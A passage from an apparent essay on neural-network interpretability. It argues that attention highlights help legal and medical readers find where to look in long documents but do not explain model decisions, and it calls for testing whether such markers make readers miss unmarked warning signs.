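Withholding the maps would also remove highlights that can help people find their way around a long document. Legal professionals checked summaries faster with attention highlights on the source text, and the doctors who commented on RetainVis asked for something that would direct them to a few points. Both groups can read the marked passage and judge it for themselves without knowing why the network gave it a high weight. The evidence therefore supports giving lay readers simple markers that suggest where to look, but not attention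 maps as explanations of a decision.

Such markers would need their own test, since the crowdworkers who judged toxic comments may have overlooked passages that weren't in red. A hospital that marks three visits in a patient's record should check whether its doctors still notice a warning sign in an unmarked visit.
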